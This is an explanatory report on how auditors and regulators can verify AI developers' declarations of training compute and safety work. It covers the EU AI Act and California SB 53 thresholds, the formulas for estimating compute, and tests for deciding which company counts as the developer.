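# Verifying declarations about who performs AI safety work or uses training compute

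## What developers declare about compute, safety work and labour

Companies that build artificial intelligence report how much computing they used to train a model, who used it, how much they devote to making the model safe, and who carried out the work. Other people have to rely on these reports. A declaration is a statement by an organisation about its computing, safety work or labour that it intends someone else to rely on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. The Board, a panel of independent scientists, notes that current rules rely on self-reporting, which it does not regard as a replacement for outside checks.

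A typical declaration appears in a model card, the technical description that a developer publishes with a model. One developer stated in such a card that it had trained a language model for 370,000 GPU hours on H100 chips. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour, and the H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which leave the developer unnamed, turn the statement into an amount of computing by multiplying the chip time in seconds by the chip's top speed and by the share of that speed actually achieved:

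370,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion operations per second × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 operations

The Commission's published figure is 6.5 × 10^23. The hours and chip type come from the card, but the Commission assumed 50% utilisation. At 35% utilisation, the total would be about 4.6 × 10^23.

An auditor would need much more than the model card to verify the reported compute figure. The developer would have to produce records of which chips ran, for how long and on which job. The auditor would also have to find out whether further training happened elsewhere, and whether the company named on the card did the training itself or paid another to do it.

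### Units and parties

The unit in the calculation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a format that allows fractions. Writers on the subject often confuse FLOP, which measures the amount of computation done, with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, under a stated rule about what counts. The choice of rule can change the total substantially. The European Commission asks developers to count, in general, all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, including computing used to generate training data with another model if the data are not publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computing used for all 100. It may leave out computing used to test the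 finished model and to run exploratory experiments that contributed only to its staff's knowledge.

Many developers rent their AI chips from compute providers, which are companies that own or run chips and rent them out. A workload is a job that runs on those chips, such as a training run, an experiment, or answering users' questions. A rented cluster can run all three in one week, so an invoice for chip hours is weak evidence of how much compute went to training unless someone has established which workloads used those hours.

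### Where declarations are made

The most exact declarations are notices to regulators. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. On the European Commission's assumptions about the H100, 10,000 of these chips would reach that threshold in a little over three weeks. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The notice must give the amount of compute to two significant figures (e.g. 2.3 × 10^25) and explain how the developer estimated it. Because developers reserve their chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to make the estimate before the large training run starts. They file through a confidential platform described in the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After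 The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that fines have been possible since 2 August 2026.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025 (SB 53) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change. A developer above the threshold does not have to publish the figure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the statute's text, lists the items required in a transparency report, including the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not compute. The declaration is therefore mostly implicit, since a company that publishes nothing under the Act is in effect claiming that it has no model above 10^26. Developers with more than $500 million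 in annual revenue, counted together with their affiliates (companies under common control), must also declare something about who did the work, by summarising how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk.

California may still change which companies the Act covers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other factors, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a company is covered. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions that will shape the law for years, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required annual independent audits. The new law does not include that requirement,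 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Declarations made under export controls concern the identity of the user more than any amount of compute. A government that restricts sales of advanced chips wants to know who will operate them, where and for what purpose, and the seller commonly asks the buyer to sign an end-user statement on these points. The statement can be accurate about the buyer, who owns and runs the chips, but miss the party the control targets if that party rents them to train a model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction, which defeats checks based on where chips are shipped or located.

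Developers have made voluntary pledges of resources for safety work, meaning research, testing and engineering intended to reduce harm from AI. In July 2023 OpenAI said that, over the next four years, it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem of keeping very capable AI systems under human control. It published no accounting rule with the pledge. Anyone checking such a pledge would first have to settle how much compute the developer had secured when it made the pledge, which projects qualify as safety work, and whether a developer that spends the whole share in the last year has kept its word.

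States might also exchange declarations under an agreement, though this is only a proposal for now. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says such an agreement could cover matters including the number and location of AI chips in use, training data and compliance with declared safety protocols. In one version, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would check that notice before releasing the chips. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Finland and Norway are leading a call for an international AI safety monitor, and that 20 more countries have signed the call and the EU supports it. The United States has resisted international regulation.

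### How an audit proceeds

An auditor first sets the rule for judging the declaration, because "370,000 GPU hours" can be correct for the main training run but wrong as a total for everything that went into the model. The auditor then splits the declaration into assertions narrow enough to test and looks for evidence on each. For the model card above, the auditor might divide the work as follows.

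| Assertion | Evidence to seek | Doubt that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The chips ran for 370,000 hours | Logs of jobs; the compute provider's invoices | The developer may have produced the logs itself |
| The chips were H100s | Purchase records; inspection of the site | Owning H100s does not prove that this job ran on them |
| The hours cover all training of this model | Records of every workload in the period | Training may have taken place at another site |
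| The named company trained the model or had it trained | Contracts, payments, staff records | Contract and money may point to different companies |

The last row leads to a dispute that more records cannot settle. If one company signed the contract while another supplied the money, staff and hardware and received the finished model, an auditor who has established every fact still cannot tell whether the declaration is true until somebody decides which company "used" the compute.

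How much evidence is enough depends on what the reader will use the answer for. Suppose a regulator only wants to know whether the model on the card exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Even if the chips had run at their full theoretical speed for all 370,000 hours, which does not happen in practice, the total would be about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the threshold. The auditor can therefore ignore the utilisation rate and look for missing hours instead. For a model declared at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, the utilisation rate might determine whether the model exceeds it.

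The audit ends with a conclusion at a stated assurance level, which is how confident a reader can be in the conclusion given the evidence the auditor saw. Accountants commonly use two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the declaration is correct in all important respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest the declaration is wrong.

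### False amounts, false parties and omissions

A declaration can misstate an amount, name the wrong party or leave something out. In hypothetical examples of each, a developer uses 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP but records 9 × 10^24; a trading company signs as the end user of 2,000 chips that its undisclosed client will install and operate; and a developer reports its main training run correctly but omits months of reinforcement learning on chips rented from a second provider. Declarations about safety work and labour can be wrong in the same ways. A company might count its ordinary security staff as safety researchers, put an outside evaluator's name on tests that its own employees ran, or not mention that an AI system did part of the work.

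Auditors need different methods to find these errors. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, distinguishes verifying declared amounts from detecting undeclared training runs. An auditor can test a declared amount by comparing the developer's figures with one another and with the compute provider's. An undeclared run leaves no statement to test, so the auditor has to start from evidence outside the developer's account, such as a list of large computing clusters, a provider's customer records or an employee willing to talk. The study has no separate category for declarations that name the wrong party. They deserve one, because a declaration can list every run and the correct amounts but still name the wrong company as responsible.

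### Motives and honest mistakes

A developer near a threshold gains by staying under it. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU expects model evaluations, reports of serious incidents and adequate cybersecurity, all of which cost money. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, so more developers now have reason to care about it. A developer may be able to stay under the threshold without lying, since Erben and colleagues warn that each definition of training compute creates an incentive to design models that comply on paper and defeat the purpose of the count. Developers are probably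 tempted to overstate their compute to investors, since a larger training run suggests a stronger model.

Chip buyers who hide the real user get hardware that the seller would otherwise have to refuse them. A compute provider earns rent from customers it does not examine closely, and can cite their confidentiality as a reason not to look. A company that pledges resources for safety gains goodwill from regulators and potential recruits when it announces the pledge, long before anyone can count what it spent. Contractors profit if they bill for expert labour but give the work to cheaper staff or software. An evaluator who wants repeat business may describe a brief test as a thorough one. States under an agreement could underreport their chips to escape a limit, or overreport them to impress a rival.

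But a discrepancy is weak evidence of any of this. Erben and colleagues examined 23 comparisons between two standard ways of estimating training compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the size of the model and its training data. The results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The European Commission accepts an error of 30% either way. An honest developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25 and crossed the threshold without knowing it.

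Two people who agree on every fact can still calculate different totals if they define training compute differently. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on its main training run and another 3 × 10^24 on generating private training data that it could reuse for other models. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission. Erben and colleagues would exclude the reusable data, so the total would be 8 × 10^24 and the developer would not have to notify. An auditor who saw only the two totals could not tell whether they differed because of definitions or fraud.

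The developer's own calculations are the best way to tell a disagreement about the rule from an error or a false statement. The Commission expects developers to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty in the result. If an auditor can follow that method from the original records to the declared figure, any remaining dispute is about the rule. If not, either the records or the declaration must be wrong, and the auditor has to find out whether anyone knew. This can matter legally in California, where the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk exempts those that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

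## Who counts as the user or performer: contract, ownership, control or benefit

People who agree on how much compute a training run took may still disagree about who used it. An auditor could define the user as the party that signed the contract, the one that owns the business, the one that directs the work, or the one that pays, bears the risk of failure and keeps the results. Usually one developer fills all of these roles. The choice matters when several companies share them, whether for ordinary commercial reasons or to keep a large developer's name out of a declaration.

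### A hypothetical training run

Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times California's threshold and thirty times the EU's. A company with ten employees signs the lease for the chips. The laboratory owns no shares in this company but prepays 90% of the rent. The laboratory's engineers run the jobs on secondment, so they work at the company but are still employed by the laboratory. After training, the company gives the laboratory the weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or train it further.

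Under the European Commission's assumptions about the H100, this run would take about 170 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips would cost about $340 million, of which the laboratory would pay just over $300 million.

If the ten-person company counts as the only developer, its duties in California may be much lighter than the laboratory's would be. According to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a transparency report for each model, while those that only reach the compute threshold must make more general disclosures. The laboratory may well have that much revenue, but a company of ten people almost certainly does not.

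### Who signed the contract

Under a contract test, the user is the nominal party, the person or company named on the contract, invoice or filing. In the example, this is the ten-person company. An auditor can identify the nominal party in minutes, and everyone involved knows who it is before training starts.

The EU's AI Act defines the provider of a general-purpose model as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, for example, a firm that has another firm develop a model on its behalf and then markets it is the provider. The laboratory would therefore be the provider if it released the model, regardless of who signed the lease. When a consortium has a model developed, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself.

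Different contract wording could change which firm counts as the provider. Suppose that, under the contract, the company develops the model for itself and then licenses it to the laboratory, which builds a chatbot on it. Under the guidelines, a firm that develops a model and first supplies it to another firm in the EU is the model's provider. The second firm is responsible only for the system it builds. The flow of money, the engineers' work and the transfer of the weights would be the same under both contracts. The Commission assesses each case on its facts, so it might still find that the company had acted on the laboratory's behalf.

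A clause can also shift the duty from one firm to another. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use on the EU market, a customer that still builds the model into a product sold there becomes the provider.

### Who owns the business

An ownership test must specify what is owned. In the example, the compute provider owns the chips, the founders own the ten-person company, and the laboratory will own the weights. Rules against money laundering concern the owners of companies. The standard definition of a beneficial owner comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2012), an intergovernmental body that sets standards in this field. It covers the natural persons who ultimately own or control a customer, and the natural person on whose behalf someone conducts a transaction. A person may have control through a chain of companies or by means other than shares.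 Only a human being can be a beneficial owner, and a company can have several.

The founders are beneficial owners of the ten-person company. Because the company rents the chips for the laboratory, an auditor following the second part of the definition would also look for the people behind the laboratory. If nobody controls it, through shares or otherwise, a bank would record the laboratory's most senior manager, although FATF adds that this procedure is for difficult cases and does not make the manager an owner. The search ends with the names of people, which helps a bank looking for a criminal, but an auditor deciding which organisation should notify a regulator about a model would do better to stop at the laboratory.

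Under this definition, benefiting from a company is not enough to make someone a beneficial owner, despite the term. *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022), by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, proposes adding anyone who "obtains or may obtain a benefit" from the company. That wording might cover the people behind the laboratory even if no one could prove that the laboratory controlled the company. It might also cover many people who gain from a company without having any say in it.

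California uses control mainly to measure a developer's size. SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines an affiliate as a person that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. It sets no percentage of shares at which control begins. The laboratory owns no shares in the company, but the company depends on it for most of the rent and for the engineers. A regulator could call this control, and the laboratory could reply that it is a customer that pays in advance. If the regulator won, it would add the laboratory's revenue to the company's, and the company could fall under the heavier duties. Affiliation would not in itself make the laboratory a developer.

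### Who directs the training

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model above the threshold and who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A laboratory that decides on the run and sends engineers to carry it out seems to meet both conditions. California could therefore probably treat it as a developer without proving that it controls the company.

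The ten-person company may also have "trained" the model. The definition does not limit a model to one developer, and the Act's list of defined terms does not include "initiated". Two companies could both be developers, or each could claim that the other was. The secondment complicates this because the contract may place the engineers under the company's managers. An auditor would have to find out who chose the data and training settings, who approved restarts after a failure, and who could have stopped the run.

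Accountants have a more detailed test for a similar problem, in the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases*. They use it to decide when a company must record something it rents as an asset in its own accounts. A contract contains a lease if it gives the customer the right to control the use of an identified asset for a period in exchange for payment. Control has two parts, and the customer must have both throughout the period:

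- the right to obtain substantially all of the economic benefits from using the asset
- the right to direct its use

In one of the IFRS Foundation's worked examples, a customer rents ten specified rail cars for five years. The customer controls the cars because it has exclusive use of them, even when they carry none of its goods, and can direct their use.

It is often less clear whether renting chips counts as a lease. If the contract specifies one hall of a data centre and the provider may replace only broken chips, the hall is an identified asset. If the provider can move the customer to other chips throughout the rental period, and would profit from doing so, there is no identified asset and so no lease. A share of a cluster that is not physically separate from the rest does not qualify either, unless it amounts to substantially all of the cluster's capacity. Much ordinary cloud rental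 is therefore probably not a lease under the standard. An auditor of AI declarations should drop the requirement for an identified asset, since a training run uses the same amount of compute whichever chips carry it out.

The two parts of control are more useful. The laboratory directs the chips through its engineers and obtains the main product, the weights. The company acquired both rights under the lease but passed them on, so an accountant might conclude that it had sublet the chips. The standard requires accountants to consider all relevant facts and circumstances. They must also combine contracts that a company made with the same counterparty at about the same time and negotiated as a package with a single commercial aim. The agreements on prepayment, secondment and weights would probably meet this condition. The chip lease would not, because the company made it with the compute provider,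 which has no connection to the laboratory. If the provider has only the lease, it would see a small company renting many chips.

Under the lease accounting standard, accountants decide at the start whether a contract contains a lease, and reassess only if its terms change. Applying that rule to these declarations would be a mistake, because a laboratory could take over a training run halfway through without anyone amending the contract.

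Under the European Commission's indicative test, a firm that modifies an existing model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the ten-person company trained the model with 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP and the laboratory finished it with another 0.7 × 10^26. The laboratory's part would be 30% of the original, just under the limit. Under this test, the second firm can supply up to a quarter of the combined total without becoming the provider, because a quarter is a third of the remaining three quarters.

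But the rule applies only to a firm that is distinct from the original provider and does not act on its behalf. Before doing the arithmetic, an auditor must therefore decide whether the two firms were really separate. The Commission suggests in a footnote that control over the weights may be important in deciding which firm made a modification.

### Who pays, bears the risk and keeps the results

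US tax law applies a version of the benefit test. A company can claim a tax credit for research unless somebody else funded it, so the authorities need a way to tell whose research it was. The rule is in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), under *Qualified research for taxable years beginning before January 1, 1986*. Despite the old date in the heading, the State of Indiana refers its tax auditors to it. Auditors must determine whether payment depends on the success of the research, and whether the contractor retains substantial rights in the results. Tax Notes, a tax publication, quotes a decision in the Fairchild case that gives the credit to "the person that bears the financial risk of failure".

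In an example from the regulation, a client pays a contractor 120 units for research whatever the outcome, and the contractor spends 150. If the contractor keeps no rights in the results, the research counts as fully funded and the contractor can claim no credit, although it spent 30 units of its own. If it may use the results in its own business, it can claim the credit on part of its spending. Of the 150 units, 126 are of a kind that qualifies, and subtracting the client's 120 leaves 6 to claim on. A contractor that can prove its total spending may instead spread the client's payment proportionally over all its costs, which leaves 25.2 units to claim on.

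In the training example, the laboratory pays 90% of the rent whether or not the model works. If it also receives exclusive rights to the weights, the research is fully funded, even though the company spends $34 million of its own money. What the company's staff learn about large training runs does not change this, because the regulation excludes incidental benefits such as experience. If the company could keep a copy of the weights and use it in its business, it would have substantial rights, and the research would count as funded only up to the amount the laboratory pays.

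The regulation also covers all agreements between the parties, not only research contracts, so an auditor could not ignore the prepayment just because it appeared in a separate loan or services agreement.

But the tax test can leave nobody responsible. If payment depends on success and the contractor keeps no substantial rights, neither side can claim the credit, which Tax Notes describes as an asymmetry. A tax authority can accept that result, but a safety regulator could not accept a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for which nobody counted as the developer, so any version of this test for declarations would need a default party.

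The incentives are also the reverse of those in tax. A company that wants a tax credit will produce evidence that the research was its own, whereas a developer that wants to avoid a duty will withhold such evidence and may design its payments around the test. For example, the laboratory could promise to pay only on delivery of a working model, so that the company appeared to bear the risk. But a company of ten people could not absorb a loss of $340 million, so an auditor would have to ask who had guaranteed the rent.

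### An investor in place of the laboratory

Now suppose the backer is an investor. It still supplies 90% of the rent, but it holds 30% of the company's shares and doesn't receive the model weights. The company's staff run the jobs, since investors don't normally send engineers.

| Test | Laboratory as backer | Investor as backer |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed? | The company | The company |
| Who owns the company? | Its founders | Its founders and the investor |
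| Who directs the training? | The laboratory | The company |
| Who pays most of the rent? | The laboratory | The investor |
| Who bears most of the risk? | The laboratory | The investor |
| Who keeps the weights? | The laboratory | The company |

When the laboratory is the backer, it pays, bears the risk and receives the results, so the benefit test identifies one party. When an investor is the backer, these are divided between parties and the test no longer has one answer. An analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, compares the tax criteria of risk and rights to the considerations in an investment decision. Financial risk alone therefore does not reliably distinguish a customer from an investor, since both lose money if the training fails. Possession of the weights distinguishes them better, because the laboratory can test, secure, release or withdraw the model, while the investor can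 do so only if it can give orders to the company.

Whether an investor with 30% of the shares controls a company depends on who holds the rest. If ten founders have 7% each, the investor is by far the largest shareholder and may be able to choose the board. If one founder holds the remaining 70%, the investor may have no influence beyond its right to vote. A 50% threshold, like the one in the US ownership rule for export controls, would exclude the investor in both cases.

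SB 53 could produce a sensible result here. The company trained the model and remains the developer. If the investor controls the company, the investor's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold, so the company's own low revenue does not by itself exempt it from the heavier duties.

### The case for tracing beneficial flows

Tracing beneficial flows means following money, staff, hardware and results to the party that supplies, directs or receives them. This is useful mainly because contracts are cheap to rewrite. A laboratory can put another company's name on a lease much more easily than it can do without the chips, its best engineers or the finished model.

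A contract test also gives developers a reason to divide their work. The laboratory could have four companies train the model in turn, each passing the weights to the next. If each declared only its own part, it would report 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold, although training the model took 3 × 10^26 in total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes treating several legal entities in formal partnership as a single developer, so the four companies would have to declare the total. The proposal would work less well against companies that cooperate without a formal agreement, because it still relies on a contract to connect them.

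A narrow account of development costs can mislead. The developer of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. According to Casper and colleagues, that figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. The issue in this case was which activities to count. A developer could also lower its reported costs by changing who carries out those activities, for example by having a separate company train the stronger model.

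Another argument for tracing is that a regulator wants the responsible party to assess the model, protect its weights and report incidents. The ten-person company cannot do these things once it has handed over the model and the seconded engineers have left, even if it filed an accurate notice. This seems a better argument than that contracts are cheap to draw up, because it applies even when the parties do not intend to deceive.

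Accountants, banks and tax authorities already look beyond who signed the contract when they classify leases, identify customers and award research credits. Their experience only partly transfers to AI. The lease accounting standard comes with worked examples and published rulings on disputed cases, and tax officials can draw on court decisions, but there is no comparable body of decisions on what it means to initiate the training of an AI model.

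### The case against

Tracing takes far more work than reading a lease. The auditor may need bank records, employment contracts, login records and evidence of where the weights went, and some of these belong to companies that never made a declaration. Compute providers have many customers, but most rent too little to matter, so confining tracing to very large runs would avoid much of this work. A 3 × 10^26 FLOP training run would need 100,000 H100s for about ten weeks, and few customers can rent on that scale.

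Confidentiality is harder to resolve. Competitors would be interested in a list of who finances a developer and where each of its engineers works, and investors may have promised to keep their terms secret. FATF has dealt with the same conflict in information sharing between countries. Under its standards, authorities should not refuse a foreign request merely because banks owe their customers secrecy, unless legal privilege or professional secrecy applies. The authority that receives the information may use it only for the purpose given in its request, unless it gets prior permission. An AI regulator could adopt similar limits, which would protect companies against publication of their information but not against leaks.

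The law is also too uncertain for a developer to predict what an auditor will find. SB 53 does not define how much influence amounts to control. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. A developer has only two weeks to notify the Commission, so it needs to know quickly whether the duty falls on it. Under a contract test, it knows on the first day. It would be unfair to accuse a company of a false declaration because a regulator later took a different view of a 30% shareholding.

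A benefit test applied carelessly would also attribute most of the industry's work to a few large investors and cloud companies. A cloud company might give a start-up cheap computing in return for shares and a portion of its sales. The cloud company pays, bears risk and profits, so it could count as the developer of the models of every start-up it backs. If both companies then declared the same runs, anyone adding up the declarations would count the compute twice. The start-up could also blame its backer whenever something went wrong.

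The lease standard remedies this by requiring both benefits and direction. It would not count a passive investor, who gains from the training but does not direct it, or a contractor, who may direct it day to day without keeping the results. Only a party with both would displace the signatory, as the laboratory would in the first example. Developers could try to evade the rule by giving direction to one company and the weights to another. A regulator could respond by holding both companies responsible when no single party has both benefits and direction.

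Payment is an even worse guide to who performed safety work. A developer normally pays for outside evaluations of its models and receives the reports. If that made the developer the performer, all of these evaluations would count as internal. For declarations about labour, an auditor should establish who did the work and who could direct it or change the findings. Who paid is relevant to the evaluator's independence, which is a separate issue.

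### Presuming that contracts are correct

A middle course would be to accept the contract unless certain warning signs appear. For runs above a legal threshold, the regulator could publish a list such as this:

- someone other than the signatory pays more than half of the rent
- people on another organisation's payroll can start, change or stop the jobs
- the weights go to an organisation that did not sign
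- the signatory lacks the money or staff for a run of this size
- several companies with the same backer declare related runs just below a threshold

The laboratory's arrangement shows the first four signs. The auditor would trace the money, staff and weights, find that the laboratory directed the training and kept the results, and treat it as the developer. The investor's arrangement shows the first sign and perhaps the fourth. After reading the investment agreement and checking who could use the weights, the auditor would still treat the company as the developer. Many honest start-ups have few staff, little revenue and a rich backer, so financial signs should prompt further questions but never decide the matter alone.

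No outsider can easily see all of the signs. A compute provider knows who pays the invoices and which accounts log in, but may not know who employs the people behind those accounts or where the weights go. The signatory knows all of this, so a regulator could require it to state who paid most of the rent, whose employees ran the jobs and who received the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers produce itemised reports that an auditor can check, and including these three answers would take little extra work. A signatory that left out the laboratory would then be making a false or incomplete statement, which an auditor could test against bank and login records.

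The scheme also needs a rule for signatories that will not or cannot explain a warning sign. Existing laws and standards often settle such cases with a default:

- Under the lease standard, a customer that cannot readily tell whether a supplier has a real right to swap an asset must presume that it has none.
- Under the US tax regulation, a contractor that does not yet know how much of its research a client will fund must treat all of it as funded, and correct the return later.
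- In the EU, a firm that cannot find out or estimate a model's original training compute must compare its modification with a third of the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk this is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The laboratory's final 0.7 × 10^26 would exceed it about twenty times over, so the laboratory would gain nothing by claiming not to know the original figure.

For declarations, the regulator could treat whoever received the weights as the developer until someone produced better evidence. It should first give that party a chance to reply, since a signatory might name the wrong one. The signatory would still be responsible for its own statement.

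A laboratory that had read the list could try to avoid showing these signs. It could lend the company the money without prepaying any rent, move its engineers to the company's payroll for six months, and use the finished model through an exclusive online connection while the weights stayed with the company. The first three signs might then disappear, but the fourth would be hard to remove, because a company with ten people and almost no revenue would still be renting $340 million worth of computing. The arrangement would also be riskier for the laboratory than only changing who signs the contract, because the engineers might decide to stay at the company and the laboratory would have to trust a very small company with the only copy of its model.

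## Checking how much training compute a developer used

Even when everyone agrees which organisation is the developer, an auditor still has to check the amount of compute it declared. No instrument records that amount directly. It can be estimated from the hardware or from the model's size and training data, but Erben and colleagues stress that both standard methods give only approximations. The two methods rely on different records, so if a developer misstates the figures used for one, the two estimates may disagree.

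### Two estimates

The calculation for the 370,000-hour model card was a hardware estimate. Its general form is:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP
- N is the number of chips
- L is how long they ran, in seconds
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second
- U is the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved on average

A developer that adds chips halfway through training applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. The peak speed depends on the number format. Chips typically work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but the European Commission (2025) counts every operation equally, whatever the format. A developer that trained in 8-bit but entered the 16-bit speed would declare about half the true amount.

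The architecture estimate ignores the chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so for them P includes only the parameters that are active for a given token.

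Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, is a convenient example because its developer, Meta, published detailed figures. The calculations below use 30.84 million H100 hours, 40% utilisation and 15.6 trillion training tokens.

Hardware: 30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Architecture: 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware estimate is about 16% higher, partly because the architecture formula leaves out the operations that relate the tokens in a text to one another. These operations increase with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues give a total of 4.06 × 10^25 for a more detailed calculation that includes them. The hardware estimate would fall to the same figure if the utilisation were 37% instead of 40%.

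An auditor could also check whether the chip hours are plausible. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which would have to run continuously for about 78 days to reach 30.84 million hours. Training runs for leading models usually last two to four months, so this is plausible. Utilisation is typically between 20% and 60%, which would put the total between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The model therefore exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and stays below California's threshold of 10^26 at any utilisation in that range.

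### Comparing the two estimates

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates so that a regulator can compare them, a comparison they call a concordance check. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, but a gap of more than tenfold would be evidence of non-compliance, as would a mismatch with other information the developer has disclosed. The regulator could ask for a fuller justification, including the inputs to each formula.

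Even a wide gap can have an innocent explanation. If a mixture-of-experts model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion at a time, an auditor who enters all 400 billion would overestimate its training compute tenfold. A larger gap can appear when a model generates its own training material. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to train on it, so an estimate that covered only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. Developers have begun to use similar methods for language models, so an auditor should ask for a separate formula for each phase of training before treating a tenfold gap as suspicious.

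A close match can also mean less than it seems to. Developers often report utilisation as the number of tokens the cluster processed per second, divided by the number it could have processed at peak speed. If R is the number of tokens actually processed per second, then:

U = 6 × P × R / (N × H)

Substituting this into the hardware formula cancels N and H and leaves 6 × P × R × L. Since R × L is the number of tokens processed, D, the result is 6 × P × D again. The developer has calculated the same estimate twice, so the agreement shows only that its arithmetic is consistent. For an independent estimate, the auditor needs a utilisation rate from another record, such as the chips' activity counters.

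### Totals close to a threshold

Suppose a developer's architecture estimate is 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its hardware estimate is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. They differ by a factor of 1.6, which is within the range expected between honest estimates, but only the hardware estimate exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues propose combining the estimates with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. This gives 1.02 × 10^25, so the developer would have to notify the Commission. But the annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower estimate. The result is then 9.9 × 10^24, and the developer would not have to notify. A regulator could make its decisions predictable by choosing one of these averages in advance, but neither adds evidence about how much compute the developer used.

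A difference of this size would not matter for a model far below the threshold, such as the one with the 370,000-hour model card. For a borderline model, the auditor needs better records of utilisation and tokens processed. Treating every borderline model as above the threshold would be simpler, and might be reasonable if the extra duties are a small burden compared with a long audit.

Raising the threshold would spare many developers from having to notify, but would create borderline cases around the new figure. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP for the EU because they expect the current figure to capture too many models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

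### False figures that agree

A developer that wants to deceive a regulator can make the two estimates agree. Suppose it trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 12.6 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation. Both estimates are then about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If it instead declares 7.5 trillion tokens and 20% utilisation, both estimates fall to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The false utilisation rate is at the bottom of the typical range, so the regulator might question it, but it would not prove anything. The chip hours are true, and the compute provider's invoices would confirm them. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's figures with one another cannot detect fraudulent reporting. To verify compute use directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

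Short of that, an auditor could look for records that the developer would find harder to falsify. Training software normally logs how many tokens the model has processed, and engineers use these logs to decide whether a run is going well. But a complete set of records for every chip may be too large to submit, and in a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour. Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages for the number of chips taking part, their utilisation and the running time. The auditor could then ask for the original logs from several randomly chosen days, which would probably expose a developer that had changed only the summary.

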